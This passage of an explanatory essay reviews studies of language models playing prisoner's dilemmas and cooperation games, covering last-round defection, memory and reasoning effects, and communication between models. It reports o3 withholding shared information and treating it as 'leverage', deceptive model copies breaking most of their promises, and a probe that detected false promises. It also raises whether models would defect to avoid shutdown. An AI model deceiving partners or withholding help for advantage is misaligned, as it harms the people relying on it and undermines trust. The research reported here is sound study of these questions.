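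Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro to the calculating player in Kreps's model, who builds a reputation and then exploits it. A simpler explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro found the best reply to a scripted opponent. Against tit for tat, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points with the usual payoffs, the most any strategy can earn. Gemini 3 Pro played only against scripted strategies, so the experiment can't show whether it would defect earlier against an opponent that also planned to defect in the last round.

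Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, point out that a player doesn't need backward induction to see the benefit of defecting in the final round, because defecting there earns more whatever the other player does. In their ten-round games with a known end, only GPT-5 defected in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 cooperated throughout.

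de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, provide some evidence that this isn't a failure to understand the game. They tested newer models in 20-round prisoner's dilemmas, and also in a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both cooperated every time in the harmony game. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma with a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. The two models seem to have understood the payoffs equally well and differed in what they did about them.

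In de Melo and colleagues' study, unlike in Affonso's games, Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round if its generous partner had a good reputation. The researchers had given the models a cover story, information about the partner's reputation and pictures of the partner's facial expressions, any of which might explain the difference.

An owner who had watched only the earlier rounds of these games would have learned very little about the last.

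### When the game will probably end soon

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) changed how long models could expect a game to last. They put two copies each of two language models into a population with ten scripted strategies, also in pairs. After every phase, strategies with above-average scores gained copies and the others lost them. The payoffs were the usual ones. The main results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini were:

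| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini's cooperation | GPT-4o mini's cooperation | Copies in the fifth phase (Gemini, GPT-4o mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (δ = 0.9) | 85% | 88% | 2, 3 |
| 25% (δ = 0.75) | 77% | 87% | 2, 2 |
| 75% (δ = 0.25) | 2% | 96% | 16, 0 |

At δ = 0.25, a player facing grim trigger expects 5.3 points from always defecting and 4 from always cooperating. Gemini switched to defecting almost every time. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than before and had died out by the third phase.

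Only Gemini and suspicious tit for tat were left by the fourth phase. Both open with defection, so the survivors earned about 1 point a round from each other, a third of what two cooperators would have earned. Gemini won by driving out its rivals, but ended up in a population with much lower scores.

In the 25% tournament, the population didn't change in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an equilibrium sweet spot, but rounding may partly explain it. With two copies of each strategy, a strategy had to score about 12% above average to be rounded up to three copies.

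In one of its written explanations, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance of ending, which made short matches likely, but chose to cooperate because doing so "could foster trust". It may have failed to draw the right conclusion from the probability, or training may have made it cooperate regardless. Pal and colleagues found that some other models also didn't respond to the chance of ending. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 kept to the same strategy whether it was 1% or 50%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as it rose.

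Trust did less harm in longer games. In another tournament, where each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played each other, a scripted strategy that inferred its opponents' types, and a few random players. After an opponent had exploited it, Claude returned to cooperation 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47%, and Gemini 9%. Claude's four copies grew to five and Gemini's to six, while GPT-4o mini's fell to three. Claude was more forgiving than GPT-4o mini and still grew, so forgiveness does not fully explain GPT-4o mini's decline. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so differences of one or two copies may be due to chance.

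### Do more capable models cooperate less?

A model may fail to cooperate because it doesn't know how, because it has worked out that defecting earns a higher payoff, or because training has given it a disposition to compete. Only the second explanation would support the fear that better strategic reasoning destroys cooperation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need games in which each predicts different behaviour.

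In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed any incentive to defect. Ten copies of a model each had two tasks at a time, and each task required pieces of information that other copies held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. The copies were told to maximise the whole group's revenue. The best policy was to ask for whatever was missing, answer every request and submit finished tasks immediately.

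A model's general ability, measured by its rating on a popular public leaderboard, did not predict how well its group did. The correlation across eight models was 0.16, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfect play would have, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

Yadav and colleagues then automated parts of the exchange. When the system made all the requests, the models had to decide only whether to share, so poor results pointed to withholding. When the system answered all the requests, poor results pointed to a lack of skill. The table shows tasks completed as a share of perfect play:

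| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to share information but did the task poorly, while o3 did the task well but withheld information. The comparison between o3 and o3-mini is poor evidence that capability reduces cooperation, because the two models did about equally badly once requests were automatic. This test is imperfect, since o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game and may have been reacting to the automatic requests themselves.

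o3 gained nothing by withholding information, so it is hard to call this a sound strategic choice. Yet 39% of its private notes explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". o3 seems to have treated the task as a negotiation because of a habit from training that did not suit the game. When Yadav and colleagues paid senders a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half of perfect play. Spelling out the best policy in the instructions also helped, roughly doubling GPT-5-mini's output.

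### Longer memories and more reasoning

Reciprocity requires some memory, but longer memory can reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. They varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

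The prisoner's dilemma was mostly an exception. Five of the seven models cooperated in essentially every round whether they saw two past rounds or 80. Cooperation fell from 92% to 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 97% to 85% for Mistral-7B. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was one of the five, but its cooperation fell from 75% to 4% in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. The 18 declines vary greatly in size, and Mistral-7B's cooperation in a trust game dropped only from 38% to 35%.

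Longer memory reduces cooperation by keeping in view old defections that a two-round history would leave out. Liu and colleagues showed this in the trust game by keeping the history at 80 rounds but replacing 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning before each move often reduced cooperation. In the game with the largest drop for Llama 3.3, the model cooperated in every round without written reasoning and in only 7% of rounds with it. Many of the written explanations listed past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

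The kind of reasoning also affected cooperation. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%, and in the trust game, which the training hadn't covered, from 35% to 100%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may partly have learned just to cooperate, since 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation. But the experiment shows that a modest amount of training can change how cooperative a model is without noticeably changing its performance on standard tests.

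The comparison by de Melo and colleagues gave more hopeful results. They first tested three older models that answer without extended reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o), then three newer ones that can reason at length before answering. Cooperation did not generally fall, with averages ranging from 43% to 57% among the older models and from 52% to 57% among the newer ones.

The newer models distinguished more sharply between partners, cooperating in 91% of rounds with a generous program and in 18% with an extortionate one. They also responded better to the incentives. In the harmony game, where defecting is a mistake, the newer models always cooperated, while the older ones cooperated only about 60% of the time. Some of the older models' defections in other games were therefore probably mistakes too.

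The newer models mostly refused to give in to extortion, as students did when they thought their opponent might be a person. Twenty rounds may have been too few for the models to discover that giving in would increase their payoffs. They may also have refused in order to change the partner's behaviour, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that retaliating would give the partner an incentive to return to cooperation.

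The older and newer models differ in training and size as well as reasoning, and de Melo and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effects of these differences. They also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but didn't ask for explanations in the main test of the older ones. Still, together with the other studies, their results are evidence against a simple rule that smarter models defect more. In Affonso's study, Anthropic's larger models and Google's newer ones were also more cooperative.

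### Promises between models

Models that can talk to each other might repair the misunderstandings that set off cycles of retaliation. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested this with Gemma-3-12B, a small open model. Copies of the model played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma without knowing how many rounds there would be, and the researchers reversed each choice with a 10% probability. They told some copies to be benevolent, some to deceive, and others only to maximise their payoff.

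Messages helped the honest players. After both players had defected, an ordinary payoff-maximising copy returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. It kept nearly all its promises to cooperate, so its partner could treat an unexpected defection as an accident. The deceptive copies broke 84% of their promises, and partners stopped trusting them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the scores to simulate selection among the three types, and the deceptive copies died out when players could communicate.

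The opposite happened in a four-player game, in which players could gather apples or do the unpaid cleaning that kept apples growing. A single deceiver among three benevolent players earned 3.8 points a round without messages and 7.1 with them, while the earnings of each benevolent player fell from 2.1 to 1.4. A betrayed player in the two-player game could stop cooperating with the deceiver, but one who stopped cleaning in the group game would also have hurt the other two honest players, just as a price war hurts innocent firms in Green and Porter's cartel.

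The researchers also looked for signs of deception inside the model. When a deceptive copy promised to cooperate, neither its message nor its written reasoning reliably showed whether it meant to keep the promise. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity perfectly separated sincere promises from false ones. This is a small step toward the transparency that program games assume. But the researchers had told the model to lie, and the data contained only 25 sincere promises and more than 1,200 false ones.

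### How far the results carry over

Adding one sentence to a prompt can sharply change a model's behaviour. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to a neutral description of the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o went from reciprocating to defecting almost every time. When the added sentence instead told the models to think about fair outcomes, all five models in the study forgave readily. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, found that dividing agents into rival teams whose members also played each other raised cooperation in two of the three small models they tested.

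Results for Llama 3.3 70B show how unstable these measurements can be. Pal and colleagues found that it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in essentially every round when it could see any of the game's history. But in Affonso's cooperation games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and 22% of the time after a defection. Affonso's figures pool several games, which may explain part of the contradiction. Anyone who wants to know how an agent will behave in a particular job should test it with the instructions it will receive there. A company will probably tell its agent to make money, which is much closer to the sentence that led three models to defect than to a neutral prompt.

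The models' training text also includes writing about the prisoner's dilemma. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, the newer models sometimes named tit for tat in their explanations, despite the cover story. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory of the literature can't account for their results, because the models adjusted to random match lengths and unfamiliar opponents. That is a fair argument against simple copying, but a model could still have learned from its training text that cooperation suits long games, and it might not apply that lesson to a contract dispute that nobody has described as a game.

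Points may not matter to a model the way money matters to a company or survival matters to a state. If a model gives up 2 points by cooperating in the last round, that is weak evidence of what it would do if defecting would protect it from being shut down or win a market for its owner. The leading models in these experiments, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are older than the strongest models of December 2026. Cooperation has changed so much between versions that the older results are a poor guide to the newer models.

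None of these experiments let a model disable its opponent or take over the opponent's future payoffs. Gemini 2.5 Flash displaced its rivals in the 75% tournament through a selection rule that the researchers applied between matches, not through a move it could choose. The last round tests only whether a model will defect when defecting is safe. To test whether a model would make itself safe from retaliation, researchers would have to let it give up some payoff to end the game early and keep its winnings.
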